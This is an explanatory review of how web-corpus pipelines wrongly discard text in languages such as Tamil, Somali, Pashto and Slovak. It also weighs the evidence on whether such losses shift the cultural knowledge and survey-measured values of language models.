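| Language | Documents, noisy version | Documents, clean version | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burmese | 176,500 | 172,400 | 2% |
| English | 3.6 billion | 1.8 billion | 50% |
| Welsh | 4.9 million | 430,700 | 91% |
| Luxembourgish | 7.6 million | 146,000 | 98% |
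| Swiss German | 7.6 million | 42,700 | 99.4% |

Most of the removed "Swiss German" was probably something else, because identifiers do badly on that language. But if only 2% of it was genuine, the filters removed about 150,000 real documents, more than three times as many as they kept. A Swiss German speaker could estimate the true share by reading a few hundred documents found only in the noisy version.

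MADLAD-400 leaves out a great deal of text even in its noisy version. Before identifying languages, it discarded every page with fewer than three lines of at least 200 characters, a rule taken from mC4.

Sampling discarded pages at random is impractical for finding text in a rare language. If one page in 100,000 is in the language, a reviewer would have to read about 100,000 pages to find one. Reviewers need a clue to search for, such as the distinctive Creole words that Dent and colleagues looked for in the documents removed from FineWeb2.

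Another approach is to run two pipelines on the same crawl and read the pages where they disagree. Kargaran and colleagues did this with about 1% of a 2024 snapshot, using GlotLID in one run and Meta's identifier in the other. They read 20 pages that at least one identifier had assigned to a minority language. GlotLID labelled ten of them correctly while Meta's identifier gave no label, and the reverse happened on two. The sample is very small, but it includes genuine text that one pipeline would have lost. Pages that both pipelines missed don't show up in this comparison either.

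## What builders of single-language corpora found

People who build a corpus for a single language can see both the kept and the rejected text, unlike auditors of a published corpus. If they speak the language, they can also tell a garbled page from an unusual one. Three reports from 2026 describe new corpora for Tamil, Somali and Pashto, and a fourth examines the Slovak part of FineWeb2.

The Tamil report, *அகரம் / Agaram 2.5B* (Kumaresan, Madhusudhanan and Kezendirane, 2026), covers wrongly rejected text in the most detail. The team trained a Tamil language model from scratch for about $13,900. They built one corpus for a trial model and a second for the model they released in October. Web text from Common Crawl made up 98% of the first corpus. The team searched more than 300 public datasets for a large, clean collection of Tamil prose to add but found none, so they turned to PDFs of books.

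### Tamil books without Tamil text

One of the PDFs was a 225-page book for teaching spoken Tamil. Software extracted 320,902 characters from it, none of them in Tamil script, because the book's Tamil was in Latin letters or a legacy font encoding. A language identifier that recognizes Tamil only in Tamil script would have missed the book.

Kumaresan and colleagues then sorted all the PDFs by what software could extract from them.

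| Collection | PDFs checked | Clean Tamil text | Only page images or an empty text layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| TamilBooksPDF | 4,062 | 1,220 | 2,302 |
| Tamil Digital Library, first batch | 1,586 | 394 | 1,124 |
| Tamil Digital Library, second batch | 8,053 | 2,633 | 5,006 |

Software could read clean Tamil directly from only 31% of the PDFs, while 62% needed OCR. Most of the rest had a corrupt text layer or very little Tamil. The accepted OCR pages yielded 329 million tokens and the readable text layers 227 million, so a pipeline without OCR would have lost about 59% of the text. The PDFs are library books, many of them scans of old prints, so the 62% isn't an estimate for PDFs on the web in general.

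### Reading what a filter rejects

OCR makes mistakes, so the team ran the scanned text through filters. One filter removed books whose share of Tamil characters fell below a threshold. It dropped 1,462 works from archive.org, an online library. Most were illustrated books, where page numbers, headings and stray marks from the pictures lowered the Tamil share. But 506 of them contained more than 50,000 Tamil characters each, and the team stopped using that threshold for scanned books.

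A similar threshold later in the pipeline worked much better after the team lowered it. It then removed 247 works. The median one had no Tamil characters, since many were English books that a library had catalogued with its Tamil books. But the threshold also removed a bilingual volume with 121,794 Tamil characters.

The clearest evidence comes from a filter that Kumaresan and colleagues wrote for passages meant for question-and-answer training data. A language model had been scoring the examples, and it gave 0.97 to one whose source passage was almost entirely a single repeated letter. The model assessed only whether the answer was faithful to the passage, and the answer had accurately copied the readable part. The team wrote the filter to catch such damage, and Kumaresan and a volunteer then read 194 of its decisions.

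One rule caused about half of the filter's rejections. Of the 41 passages they read that this rule had rejected, 37 were usable Tamil. If those 41 are a fair sample, between 77% and 96% of the rule's rejections were wrong, and these mistakes made up nearly half of all the filter's rejections.

The rule had looked safe because the team had tested it on clean text and seen that it rarely rejected any. That test measures the wrong thing, for the same reason that a low false positive rate doesn't guarantee a clean corpus in a rare language. Let $d$ be the share of passages that are damaged, $r$ the share of damaged passages that the rule catches, and $f$ the share of usable passages that it rejects. The share of its rejections that are wrong is

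$$w = \frac{(1-d)f}{(1-d)f + dr}$$

If 1% of passages are damaged, and the rule rejects a third of those and 3% of the usable ones, then out of 10,000 passages it rejects 33 damaged ones and 297 usable ones. That means 90% of its rejections are wrong, but a developer who looks only at the 3% rate will think the rule is harmless.

The team concluded that builders should judge a filter by reading what it removes. It has since included the number of wrong rejections in its reported results. The check takes little work, since reading 41 passages was enough to expose the faulty rule.

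The filter also let bad text through. Of 60 passages that the team had added from archive.org scans, 37 were unusable. Some were watermarks repeated down the page, some were the front matter of theses, and others were garbled text. Changing the cutoff wouldn't fix this, because some of the damaged text resembled good text. For example, OCR sometimes turned *nāṭiyum* into *tāṭiyum*, and since both are real Tamil words, a wordlist check can't catch the error. For text that had to be accurate, the team switched to typed sources and kept the scans for general training.

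### Old words that look like damage

For the second corpus, the team designed a new score for garbled text. It adds up three rates, with the last one counted twice:

$$g = \text{unknown words} + \text{short fragments} + 2 \times \text{invalid spellings}$$

An unknown word is one that appears fewer than three times in 400,000 clean web documents, and an invalid spelling is a sequence of signs that Tamil writing doesn't allow. A document counts as damaged at 0.35 and as garbled at 0.45.

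Classical Tamil literature is about two thousand years old, and much of its vocabulary is rare on the web. A poem with 40% of its words missing from the web vocabulary scores at least 0.40 and counts as damaged, even if every letter is correct. The score flagged 29% of the text from Project Madurai, a volunteer archive of typed Tamil literature. Invisible joining characters in the files also raised the scores.

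Kumaresan and colleagues say that the flagged classical texts read fine, but they read only three of them, and one had a problem. The score flagged 29%, but how much of that it flagged wrongly is uncertain. The mechanism is still clear enough, and the team stopped using the score on classical texts.

They checked the score on other text by reading 40 documents.

| Documents read | Result |
|---|---|
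| 20 flagged | 12 garbled, 7 damaged but readable, 1 clean |
| 10 unflagged web documents | All clean |
| 10 unflagged OCR documents | 3 garbled, the others clean or damaged but readable |

In all three garbled documents that the score missed, the OCR program had read straight across a two-column page. Each word was correct, so the score stayed low, but the sentences made no sense.

Removing duplicates can also discard good text. Programs usually group near-copies in chains, so if A resembles B and B resembles C, all three go into one group, even if A and C have nothing in common. Tamil news sites share a lot of boilerplate, which had linked 259,644 documents into a single group. Keeping only one of them would have discarded all the rest, yet the pairs the team checked from this group had similarities of only 0 to 0.43. The team changed the rule so that a document in a large group is removed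 only if it directly matches a better one. The pairs they checked after the change had similarities of at least 0.62.

A later filter, meant to catch data files by their very long lines, removed 13,521 documents. A spot check showed that most were ordinary maths pages with no line breaks. An AI coding agent found several faults of this kind by reading the finished corpus after it had passed the automatic checks.

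The report doesn't show how much these corrections improved the model. OCR text made up only about 2% of the main training stage, and the team didn't train a second model without it.

### Faults in existing Somali corpora

Somali has about 25 million speakers and is written in Latin letters. For *SomaliWeb v1*, Dahir (2026) combined the Somali text from HPLT v2, CC-100 and Wikipedia and cleaned it again, which reduced 1.37 million documents to 819,322. Dahir describes the result as the first documented Somali corpus for training language models that has its own tokenizer and language identification test, but Suchomel and Rychlý (2016) had already published a cleaned, deduplicated collection of 79.7 million tokens in *Somali Web Corpus*.

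HPLT v2 was the largest source, and its builders had already cleaned it. Dahir reports three remaining faults:

| Fault | Share of HPLT v2's Somali documents |
|---|---|
| Exact copies, ignoring capitals and spacing | 17.3% |
| Repairable mojibake | 56.1% |
| Near-copies among the documents left after removing exact ones | 10.7% |

The 56% figure for mojibake is probably much too high. Dahir ran the repair program ftfy and counted every document in which it changed at least one character. By default, ftfy also makes harmless changes, such as replacing curly quotation marks with straight ones. Somali uses the apostrophe as a letter, as in *su'aal* ("question"), so an undamaged page with curly apostrophes would count as garbled. Dahir doesn't report the settings, so the figure is best read as an upper limit.

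Very little of the text seemed to be in the wrong language. A second identifier, langdetect, rejected 0.2% of the documents, most of which it labelled English. Dahir chose langdetect after testing three identifiers on 200 texts, 40 each in Somali, English, Arabic, French and Swahili. The counts below are calculated from his published scores.

| Identifier | Somali texts found (of 40) | Other texts labelled Somali (of 160) | Somali F1 |
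|---|---|---|---|
| langdetect | 38 | 8 | 0.884 |
| GlotLID | 29 | 1 | 0.829 |
| fastText | 3 | 0 | 0.140 |

fastText missed 37 of the 40 Somali texts, which is a serious failure even on such a small test. The difference between langdetect and GlotLID could be chance, and it also depends on the task. Eight false positives in 160 is a rate of 5%, which would fill a Somali corpus with other languages if somebody ran langdetect on an open crawl. Dahir used it only on text that other tools had already labelled as Somali, where finding nearly all the Somali matters more.

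GlotLID labelled the 11 Somali texts it missed as other African languages, such as Oromo, Wolof and Kinyarwanda. langdetect covers only 55 languages and has no labels for these, so it can't make the same mistakes, but it may accept Oromo text as Somali. The test doesn't measure this because it includes no Oromo. One person labelled the whole test set.

Dahir's own quality filter has a familiar bias toward text that resembles its reference set. It scores each document by the share of its five-character sequences that also occur in 2,221 longer Somali Wikipedia articles, then drops the lowest-scoring 15% of documents. This removed 21% of the Wikipedia articles still in the corpus. Articles in the reference set match themselves perfectly, so the removed ones must be shorter articles outside it. About 40% of the articles outside the set failed. Dahir warns that the filter also gives lower scores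 to news with many Somali names.

He read 20 documents from the finished corpus, and all were good Somali. He doesn't report reading any of the roughly 145,000 documents that the quality filter rejected, so nobody knows how many of those were good too.

The finished corpus contains only standard Somali. GlotLID found no documents in Maay Maay, a related variety spoken in southern Somalia. Dahir suggests that people seldom write it online, that the earlier corpora filtered it out, or that GlotLID fails to recognise it. His data can't distinguish between these explanations.

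### Where the extra Pashto came from

*PashtoCorp* (Rahman, 2026) describes a corpus of 2.81 million Pashto documents, or 1.25 billion words. FineWeb2 has about 484,000 Pashto documents and HPLT v2 about 466,000. The published counts don't show that these two large corpora filtered out more than four fifths of the Pashto on the web.

| Source | Documents | Share of the gap to FineWeb2 |
|---|---|---|
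| FineWeb2 | 483,890 | |
| Other corpora made from web crawls | 963,709 | 41% |
| News sites, PDFs and other separate sources | 1,363,314 | 59% |
| Total | 2,810,913 | |

Rahman wrote 32 programs to download particular websites. One site, Azadi Radio, supplied 720,871 documents, more than half of the documents from outside the crawl corpora. The rest of the gap comes from combining several crawl corpora.

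Some of this gap may still be due to filtering. Common Crawl may have captured an Azadi Radio page that FineWeb2's filters then removed, or it may never have visited the page. Someone could check by looking up the scraped addresses in Common Crawl's index and among the removed documents in Hugging Face's *fineweb-2* repository. Rahman did neither, so the share of the gap due to filtering is unknown.

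Part of the gap is probably repeated text. Rahman removed exact copies but not near-copies, whereas FineWeb2's builders removed both. When Kumaresan and colleagues pooled Tamil crawl corpora and removed near-copies, HPLT v2's contribution fell from an estimated 3.15 billion tokens to 1.05 billion. If Pashto corpora overlap as much, many of the 963,709 additional crawl documents are slightly different copies of pages already in the collection.

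PashtoCorp also filters out mixed-language text by requiring at least 70% of a document's words to be in Arabic script, which Pashto uses. A page with 60 words of Pashto and 40 of English fails, and so does Pashto typed in Latin letters. An Urdu or Persian page passes because the rule checks only the script. The filter removed 1,084,231 documents. Rahman gives this as 18.6% of the raw collection, but by his own counts of kept and removed documents it is 25%. He describes the rejects as code-switched and mislabelled text but doesn't say how many were of each kind.

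The PDFs make up only 0.6% of the documents but contribute 35% of the distinct words, and Rahman concludes that books and reports are worth collecting early. The advice is sensible, but the vocabulary count is weak support for it because badly extracted PDFs would also add many distinct words. Every misread letter can create a "word" that occurs nowhere else. Someone would need to read a sample of the 2.2 million new words to see how many are Pashto.

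Rahman also continued training an older multilingual model on 100 million words from the corpus. The model got better at predicting Pashto text from the same corpus, but no better at recognising offensive social media posts, which contain informal words and spellings that the corpus lacks. He didn't train a comparison model on FineWeb2's Pashto alone, so the experiment can't show how much the extra documents helped.

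### An AI agent inspects the Slovak web

*Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (October 2026) tests a cheaper way to inspect a large corpus. The researchers gave an AI agent, a language model that uses tools over many steps, access to the 26.5 million Slovak documents in FineWeb2. The agent could run statistics on the whole corpus without limit but read no more than 300 documents. The researchers told it to look for systematic faults but didn't name any. For each fault, it had to write a simple rule that picks out the affected documents, so anyone can count them and run the same check on a later release.

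Three runs with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 cost $2.21 to $2.84 each and produced seven different rules. A native speaker then labelled a mixed sample of documents without knowing which rule, if any, had selected each one. A document counted as faulty if it was mostly or partly Czech, in another language, or useless as text.

| What the rule selects | Share of the corpus (%) | Faulty documents in the sample |
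|---|---|---|
| Machine-generated pages on free web hosts | 5.32 | 14 of 19 |
| Adult spam, widest rule | 0.39 | 16 of 19 |
| Adult spam outside Slovak and Czech domains | 0.36 | 10 of 12 |
| Adult spam, strictest rule | 0.20 | 20 of 20 |
| Czech or mixed Czech and Slovak | 0.17 | 17 of 21 |
| The same, without the free web hosts | 0.12 | 9 of 17 |
| Machine-translated health articles | 0.28 | 1 of 14 |
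| Random documents, for comparison | | 2 of 25 |

The speaker's labels supported six of the seven rules. The largest fault in the corpus is a network of 1.4 million pages about money and jobs, assembled from scraped fragments. It accounts for 12% of the words and reached 39% of the documents from one snapshot in early 2023. It passed every filter, and 87% of it would also have passed much stricter settings for language score and duplication.

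The agent flagged the health articles because they were machine-translated from Russian and copied across many sites, but the Slovak speaker found them readable. After the speaker had given 12 of the 14 labels, the researchers clarified that fluent pages count as useless if they exist only to place links or keywords. The result might have been different under the final instructions. Only one person labelled the documents, so the labels don't measure how often two Slovak speakers would agree.

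The same model found faults more efficiently without the agent's tools. When the researchers showed it 300 documents with the lowest language scores, it produced four rules that the labels supported, for $1.03. Each agent run produced two or three such rules. Even a random sample exposed the free-host network, since a sample of 300 contains about 16 of its pages. The agent's advantage was that it also measured how much of the corpus each rule affects.

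Like the earlier audits, this one can't identify Slovak text that the pipeline lost, but it gives an example of how cleaning could lose more. The rules for Czech select documents that three language identifiers all label as Czech. In a trial run, the agent noticed that all three often mislabel informal Slovak typed without accents, and about half of the selected documents it checked weren't faulty. The speaker found a similar share for the narrower rule, judging 8 of the 17 documents acceptable. If a builder used that rule as a filter, nearly half of the documents it removed would be removed wrongly, and many of those would be everyday writing.

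The researchers also provide a program that turns the rules into a list of documents to delete. Applying all seven rules would remove 6% of the documents and 16% of the words. The health articles alone contain 3% of the words, and the speaker accepted 13 of the 14 they read.

### How far the findings apply to other languages

The Tamil scores show that a vocabulary taken from the web can make old literature look damaged. The same could happen in any language whose older writing uses words that are rare online. The size of the effect may differ elsewhere, because the 29% depends on Tamil's history, the web pages behind the wordlist and the chosen cutoff. The 37 wrong rejections out of 41 likewise reflect a single rule that one team wrote.

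Faults in shared software are more likely to recur in other languages. The Slovak researchers ran two general tests on 11 languages besides Slovak in FineWeb2. In ten of them, as in Slovak, they found language scores slightly above the supposed maximum of 1. This is harmless and comes from the way fastText calculates its scores. The researchers couldn't reuse the seven rules because those describe Slovak pages, and they didn't run the agent on the other languages.

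The four languages aren't a representative sample either. Each has millions of speakers, hundreds of thousands of web documents and someone able to build or inspect a corpus. Builders who find faults also have more reason to publish than those who find none. A language with little online text besides the Bible and Wikipedia may have no library of scanned books to add. A team working on such a language might lose far more text to the language identifier than to a quality filter. It would have to search other languages' rejected pages to find out.

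## Whether lost text changes the values models learn

A model learns nothing from a page that the pipeline discarded, so it will probably know less about the people who write such pages. Whether it also ends up with different values is a harder question. The answer is yes only if four things are true:

1. Pipelines lose some groups' text more often than other groups' text.
2. The lost text expresses different values from the text that stays.
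3. Training on the text that stays gives a model different values from training on all of it.
4. The later training that turns the model into a chatbot doesn't remove the difference.

There is good evidence that pipelines lose text unevenly. For example, CLD2 removed English pages from Eastern Asian sites 2.4 times as often as those from Northern European sites, and language identifiers trained on the Bible favour religious text in small languages. The evidence that this changes the values models learn is much weaker, and most of the research is about cultural knowledge, not values.

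### Knowledge, values and language

Cultural knowledge consists of facts, such as what Danes eat at Christmas or how people in Japan greet a superior. Values concern what is good, important or acceptable, and people in the same country disagree about them. A language model's "values" here are patterns in its answers, such as usually favouring one side when asked about divorce or obedience in children. Researchers can measure these patterns whether or not the model has beliefs.

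A model can know that values differ between countries without acting on that knowledge. Plum, Lutgen and colleagues (2025), in *Identity-Aware Large Language Models require Cultural Reasoning*, describe research in which models recognised these differences but often gave advice that ignored them. They also discuss NormAd, a test of about 2,600 short stories about social norms in 75 countries. Even when the prompt stated the relevant norm, the best model got about 82% right, compared with about 95% for people. The models in these tests are now old, but the distinction between what a model knows and how it behaves still matters for judging newer evidence.

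Language is also a poor substitute for culture. *The Culture Funnel* (Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to tag training data for cultural content and the places it describes. The table shows the most common places in its sample of cultural texts from the web corpus CulturaX.

| Language | Most common | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | Ethiopia, 73% | Turkey, 3% | Eritrea, 2% |
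| Portuguese | Brazil, 74% | Portugal, 11% | United States, 1% |
| Spanish | Spain, 32% | Mexico, 13% | Argentina, 13% |
| Arabic | Egypt, 19% | Saudi Arabia, 11% | Morocco, 6% |
| English | United States, 18% | India, 8% | United Kingdom, 4% |

Losing Amharic pages would mostly remove text about Ethiopia, while losing Arabic pages would remove a little text about each of many countries. A corpus can also contain plenty of Spanish text but little about Mexico. Mexico has more than twice Spain's population, but its share of these texts is less than half of Spain's.

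When Sahu and colleagues added languages to a dataset one at a time, the number of places kept growing, but the share of cultural texts soon stopped rising. India was the most common place overall, partly because they sampled 10,000 documents from each language other than English and India has many languages.

### How surveys compare models with people

The World Values Survey asks representative samples of people in many countries the same questions about religion, family, politics and morals. Its seventh wave surveyed 93,728 people in 64 countries between 2017 and 2022, according to *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026). *Aligned but Flattened* (2026) reports that the questionnaire has 259 questions, which interviewers ask in local languages. Researchers who study models' values rely heavily on the survey because, as *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation*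 (2026) points out, no other kind of data covers so many countries in a comparable form.

The survey is an imperfect measure of a country's values, because some of its answers are nine years old and a country's position depends on which questions a researcher picks. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026), an audit of the advice that three models give, uses survey answers to score ten countries from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist). Japan gets 4.07 and the United States 3.52, although psychologists have long treated Japan as the more collectivist of the two. A model that gave Japanese users individualist advice would therefore look well aligned on this scale, but not on one that reflected the traditional view.

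Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, tested whether models that are better at a language also match its speakers' values more closely. They combined the World Values Survey with its European counterpart and chose questions on which people can be for or against something. For each question, they calculated the share of each country's population in favour.

They then asked a model to imagine surveying ten random people on the same topic. The prompts were in Danish, Dutch, English or Portuguese and named no country, since real users rarely mention their nationality. GPT-3.5 marked each imagined reply as for or against, which gave the model its own share in favour. The alignment score is the rank correlation between the two sets of shares.

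A rank correlation compares only the order of the topics. Suppose 90% of Danes support one policy, 60% a second and 20% a third, and 70%, 50% and 40% of the model's imagined Danes support them. The order is the same, so the correlation is a perfect 1, even though the model makes Danish opinion look far more evenly divided than it is.

The researchers tested three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 and three OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o.

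| Language | Better Gemma models | Better OpenAI models | Models closer to US than to local values |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Closer to survey | Closer to survey | 6 of 6 |
| Danish | Closer to survey | No clear change | 3 of 6 |
| Dutch | Closer to survey | Further from survey | 5 of 6 |
| Portuguese | Closer to survey | No clear change | 0 of 6 |

Being better at a language therefore doesn't reliably bring a model closer to the values of the people who speak it. With only three models in each family, one unusual model could change the result for a language.

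The best alignment scores were only about 0.4. Most pairs of countries in the study had correlations between 0.7 and 0.95, so a survey of Americans would predict Danish opinion much better than any of these models did. The two figures come from slightly different kinds of correlation, but that can't account for such a large gap.

Much of the problem is noise. The models' answers changed a lot when the researchers reworded the prompt, and a model with inconsistent answers can't match any country well. A model's consistency predicted its alignment better than its language ability did. Some of the apparent cultural mismatch may therefore be unrelated to culture.

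Rystrøm and colleagues reasoned that if the original training text determined a model's values, its answers in Danish and Dutch should match the values of people in Denmark and the Netherlands. If later training, which is mostly in English, determined the model's values, the answers should lean American. The Dutch results mostly lean American, the Danish results are split, and the Portuguese results show no American lean. The amount of text in each language doesn't explain the pattern either, since the web has far more Dutch than Danish.

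*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (July 2026) uses 101 survey questions in seven languages to test four models: Qwen3-235B, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It compares the models' Arabic answers with surveys from Egypt, Jordan and Morocco separately, and examines whether naming the country in the prompt brings the answers closer to that country's survey. Surveying finished models this way can show how much a prompt changes their answers, but not whether a filter caused the gap between their answers and people's, because the training text stays the same throughout.

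The same limit applies to tests of knowledge. *MSQA* (2026) tested 21 leading models on 1,064 questions from local sources in 11 language groups. Models with strong multilingual scores still did much worse on some local cultures, in a pattern that fits uneven coverage in the training data. Letting the models look things up gave only limited, uneven gains. *CultureScope* (2025) found that performance on questions about Spanish and Chinese culture depended on cultural knowledge, not just knowledge of the language. Lost text could explain some of these gaps, but so could a shortage of text in the first place.

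### Whether the missing text expresses different values

Losing text changes the mix of views in a corpus only if the pipeline removes one view more often than another. Let $q$ be the share of pages on some topic that are in favour, $a$ the share of those pages that the pipeline removes, and $b$ the share of the other pages that it removes. The share in favour afterwards is

$$q' = \frac{q(1-a)}{q(1-a) + (1-q)(1-b)}$$

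If $a$ and $b$ are equal, $q'$ equals $q$, so a pipeline could discard 90% of a language's pages without changing the mix of views.

Moderate regional differences in removal rates don't change the mix of views much either. Suppose that half of the pages about a policy come from Northern Europe, where 80% are in favour, and half from Eastern Asia, where 40% are, so that 60% are in favour overall. In the test on English websites, Gopher's rules removed 26% of the Northern European pages and 31% of the Eastern Asian ones. At those rates, the share in favour would rise to only 60.7%, provided that removal doesn't depend on what a page argues. Who writes on the web probably matters much more. Even before any filter runs, English's share of Common Crawl pages is more than twice its share of the world's speakers.

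The shift could be far larger within a small language. Suppose a language has 1,000 pages online, of which 100 are scripture. If the pipeline keeps 90 of the scripture pages but only 60 of the other 900, scripture goes from 10% of the pages to 60%. A model trained on the result would get most of its examples of the language from one tradition's writing about family, duty and sin.

No one knows whether anything like this happens to the values in real corpora. Studies of filters have recorded the subjects of removed pages and their writers' regions, dialects and occupations, but those are only clues to the writers' values. An English product page from Taiwan may contain nothing about religion or divorce, so a filter could remove it without changing the mix of views on either.

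The tags in *The Culture Funnel* don't show what filtering removed, because Sahu and colleagues sampled CulturaX after its builders had filtered it. The tags also cover much more than values. Facts and general references, such as a mention of a festival, a dish or a named person, made up most of what the tagger marked as cultural. Researchers would have to tag the rejected pages in a similar way, with a separate tag for the writer's position, to learn which values filtering removed.

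### What the training text does to cultural knowledge

The link between training text and cultural knowledge is much better established. Li, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, traced the output of the model OLMo-7B back to Dolma, its public training corpus. They gave the model openings such as "My neighbor is Japanese. At dinner, my neighbor probably likes to eat" and collected 300 continuations for each of 110 cultures, then did the same for clothing.

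For every dish or garment the model produced, the researchers searched Dolma for documents linking it to the culture. In the main rule, a document counted if the two appeared within 2,048 tokens of each other and the document mentioned that culture at least as often as all others combined. They then calculated

$$\text{contribution score} = \frac{\text{documents linking the item to the culture}}{\text{all documents that mention the item}}$$

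If one culture's score for an item was far above the other cultures' scores, the researchers concluded that the model had memorised the link between them. They found this for 46% of the food items and 26% of the clothing items. Cultures that appear frequently in Dolma had more memorised items, and some that appear rarely had none. For those cultures, the model tended to produce generic items, such as a T-shirt, or items from another culture, as when it described a Korean neighbour wearing a kimono.

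Li and colleagues' results are good evidence that a model's knowledge of a culture depends on how often the culture appears in the corpus. The evidence is still correlational, because they didn't remove documents and retrain the model. They also worked with the text that survived Dolma's filters, so the results don't show how many cultures were rare because of filtering.

In their review *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) describe a plausible mechanism for the effect. Each training text slightly adjusts a model's parameters, so the total adjustment for a fact depends on how often the fact occurs. Adjustments for common text can overwrite those for rare facts. If a corpus lost half of all mentions of both pizza and a dish it mentions only 40 times, the model's knowledge of the rarer dish would therefore probably suffer more.

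The closest thing to a controlled test of filtering comes from image models. In *No Filter*, Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) trained models to match web pictures with their captions. One kind of model used only English captions, which was then the usual practice. Another used captions in all languages, and a third used those same global captions machine-translated into English. The researchers trained three models of each kind, each on 10 billion picture-caption pairs, so the amount of training can't explain the differences. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

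| Test | English only | All languages | All, translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming landmarks worldwide | 43.8 | 46.2 | 49.5 |
| Naming household objects in 63 countries | 48.5 | 48.8 | 50.0 |
| Concepts chosen by speakers of five languages | 68.3 | 69.1 | 70.0 |
| Identifying the country of a photo | 23.2 | 37.1 | 36.5 |
| ImageNet, mostly Western photos | 70.4 | 66.8 | 68.2 |

The English-only models were worse at recognizing images from the rest of the world. One of them labelled the Milad Tower in Tehran as Toronto's CN Tower. The gap was largest on the country test, in which the researchers gave a simple classifier up to 25 example photos per country. The classifier could use only the features the model had extracted from each photo.

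Every model recognized household objects from richer homes more easily. The English-only version scored 32.5 percentage points higher on photos from the richest homes than on those from the poorest, compared with 27.4 points for the version with translated captions. Lifting the English-only filter to include global captions also improved results on photos from Indonesia, Turkey and China, but not on Tamil and Swahili concepts.

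A developer who looked only at ImageNet would have kept the filter, since it raised that score by two to four points.

An ordinary identification error would probably have a smaller effect than the experiment found. The experiment's filter deliberately removed every caption in another language, whereas a faulty identifier loses only some of the text in a language. The tests also do not measure values, since a model can recognise a mosque in any country without favouring any view on religion in its answers.

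### Whether more knowledge changes values

In *Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models*, Liu, Korhonen and Gurevych (2025) gave models extra training on different kinds of text and then compared their answers with responses to the World Values Survey. The comparison covered 44 questions about social values and norms in Britain, China, Germany, Japan and Mexico. For each country, the models answered as 1,000 survey respondents, using details such as their age, education and job.

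The researchers measured the gap between the model's answers and the country's with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If a share $P(k)$ of the model's answers and a share $Q(k)$ of the survey's answers choose option $k$, then for one question

$$D = \sum_k P(k)\,\ln\frac{P(k)}{Q(k)}$$

The divergence is zero when the model's answers split exactly as the country's do. If a country splits 80 to 20 on a question and the model splits 50 to 50, the divergence is 0.22. The next table gives the average over all questions and countries for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta.

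| Extra training | Divergence from the survey |
|---|---|
| None | 0.601 |
| Conversations about facts from Wikipedia pages on the five cultures | 0.601 |
| Role-played conversations about local food, holidays, dances and music | 0.613 |
| Single maths problems | 0.590 |
| Conversations about maths | 0.582 |
| Social conversations, unfiltered | 0.564 |
| Social conversations, filtered | 0.511 |

Cultural facts didn't bring the model any closer to the survey, and maths brought it only slightly closer. Invented conversations did help. In them, two people from a culture deal with an everyday situation, and notes explain what each speaker intends. Only about 500 of these conversations passed the filter, so a small amount of the right text can move the measured values.

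Some of the World Values Survey's answers may have leaked into the training text. A larger model wrote the social conversations using descriptions of each culture taken partly from the Inglehart–Welzel map, which researchers draw from the survey. The role-played conversations about food and holidays came from the same process and didn't help, which suggests that a leak doesn't fully explain the gain. The gain also varied between models. It was tiny for Mistral 7B, and the largest Qwen model got slightly worse.

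The facts also had little chance to have an effect, because the Wikipedia experiment used only 200 conversations and took place after the model's main training. Including millions of pages about a country in that training could have a larger effect.

Liu and colleagues measured values with and without their filter, a GPT-4 model that discarded conversations it classified as badly written or untypical of the culture. The answers were closer to the survey with the filter than without it. Web filters don't select for cultural fit, so this result provides little direct evidence about them, but it does show that the choice of which text to keep can affect measured values.

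The contrast between facts and conversations suggests how web filters could do the same. Filters that favour text resembling Wikipedia keep facts and tend to remove chatty writing. If models learn values mainly from people talking to each other, these filters could remove the text that matters most for values without changing scores on knowledge tests. This is a guess, because the conversations were synthetic and no one removed conversations from the original training text.

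Training on plain text seems to change a model's values less predictably. Liu and colleagues cite Choenni and colleagues (2024), who further trained models on texts such as news and the Bible. The models' values shifted, but the researchers couldn't reliably steer them towards a particular culture. A corpus that is mostly scripture may therefore change a model's values without making its answers resemble those of the language's religious speakers.

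Sahu and colleagues also found that extra cultural text achieved little by itself. They continued training a small multilingual model on just the 15% of an instruction dataset that their tagger had marked as cultural. Its score on NormAd, the test of social norms, rose by 0.2 points, while its maths score fell by 5. In a second experiment, they trained on the whole dataset with the tags attached as labels. The NormAd score was 8 points higher than after training on the same data without labels, so the way a developer presents the text can matter as much as the amount.

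### What later training can change

After the main training on web text, developers train a model on examples of instructions, preferences between answers expressed by people or other models, and worked solutions to problems. Sahu and colleagues' tags show that these datasets contain much less about culture than the web does.

| Dataset | Purpose | Texts tagged as cultural |
|---|---|---|
| CulturaX | Main training | 65% |
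| Dolci Instruct | Following instructions | 12% |
| UltraFeedback | Learning preferences | 18% |
| OpenThoughts | Reasoning | 0.8% |
| Aya | Instructions written by a multilingual community | 68% |

The paper describes a steady decline in the cultural share from one stage to the next, but the share is larger in the preference data than in the instruction data. The comparison is also uneven because the researchers tagged whole web pages but only the prompts in the other datasets, and a long page has more room to mention a festival than a one-line question. People also didn't agree well on what counts as cultural. For English texts, their agreement was 0.32, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

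None of this can explain away a drop from 65% to under 1%. The reasoning set is nearly all maths, so later training on data like this is unlikely to supply knowledge that the main training missed. It might also erase some of what the model had already learned, and Sahu and colleagues say they don't know how much of that knowledge survives.

The image models provide one measure of how much can be repaired by later training. Pouget and colleagues trained some models first on English captions and then on translated captions from around the world. The scores below measure how well the models named landmarks.

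| Training | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| English captions throughout | 43.8 |
| Global captions for the last sixth | 46.2 |
| Global captions for the last third | 49.2 |
| Global captions throughout | 49.5 |

Switching to global data for the last third of training closed almost the whole gap. The researchers still recommend starting with global data, because switching late lowered ImageNet accuracy. Models that switched for the last sixth of training scored 68.5% on ImageNet, while models with the same proportion of global captions mixed in from the start scored 70.3% and did just as well on landmarks.

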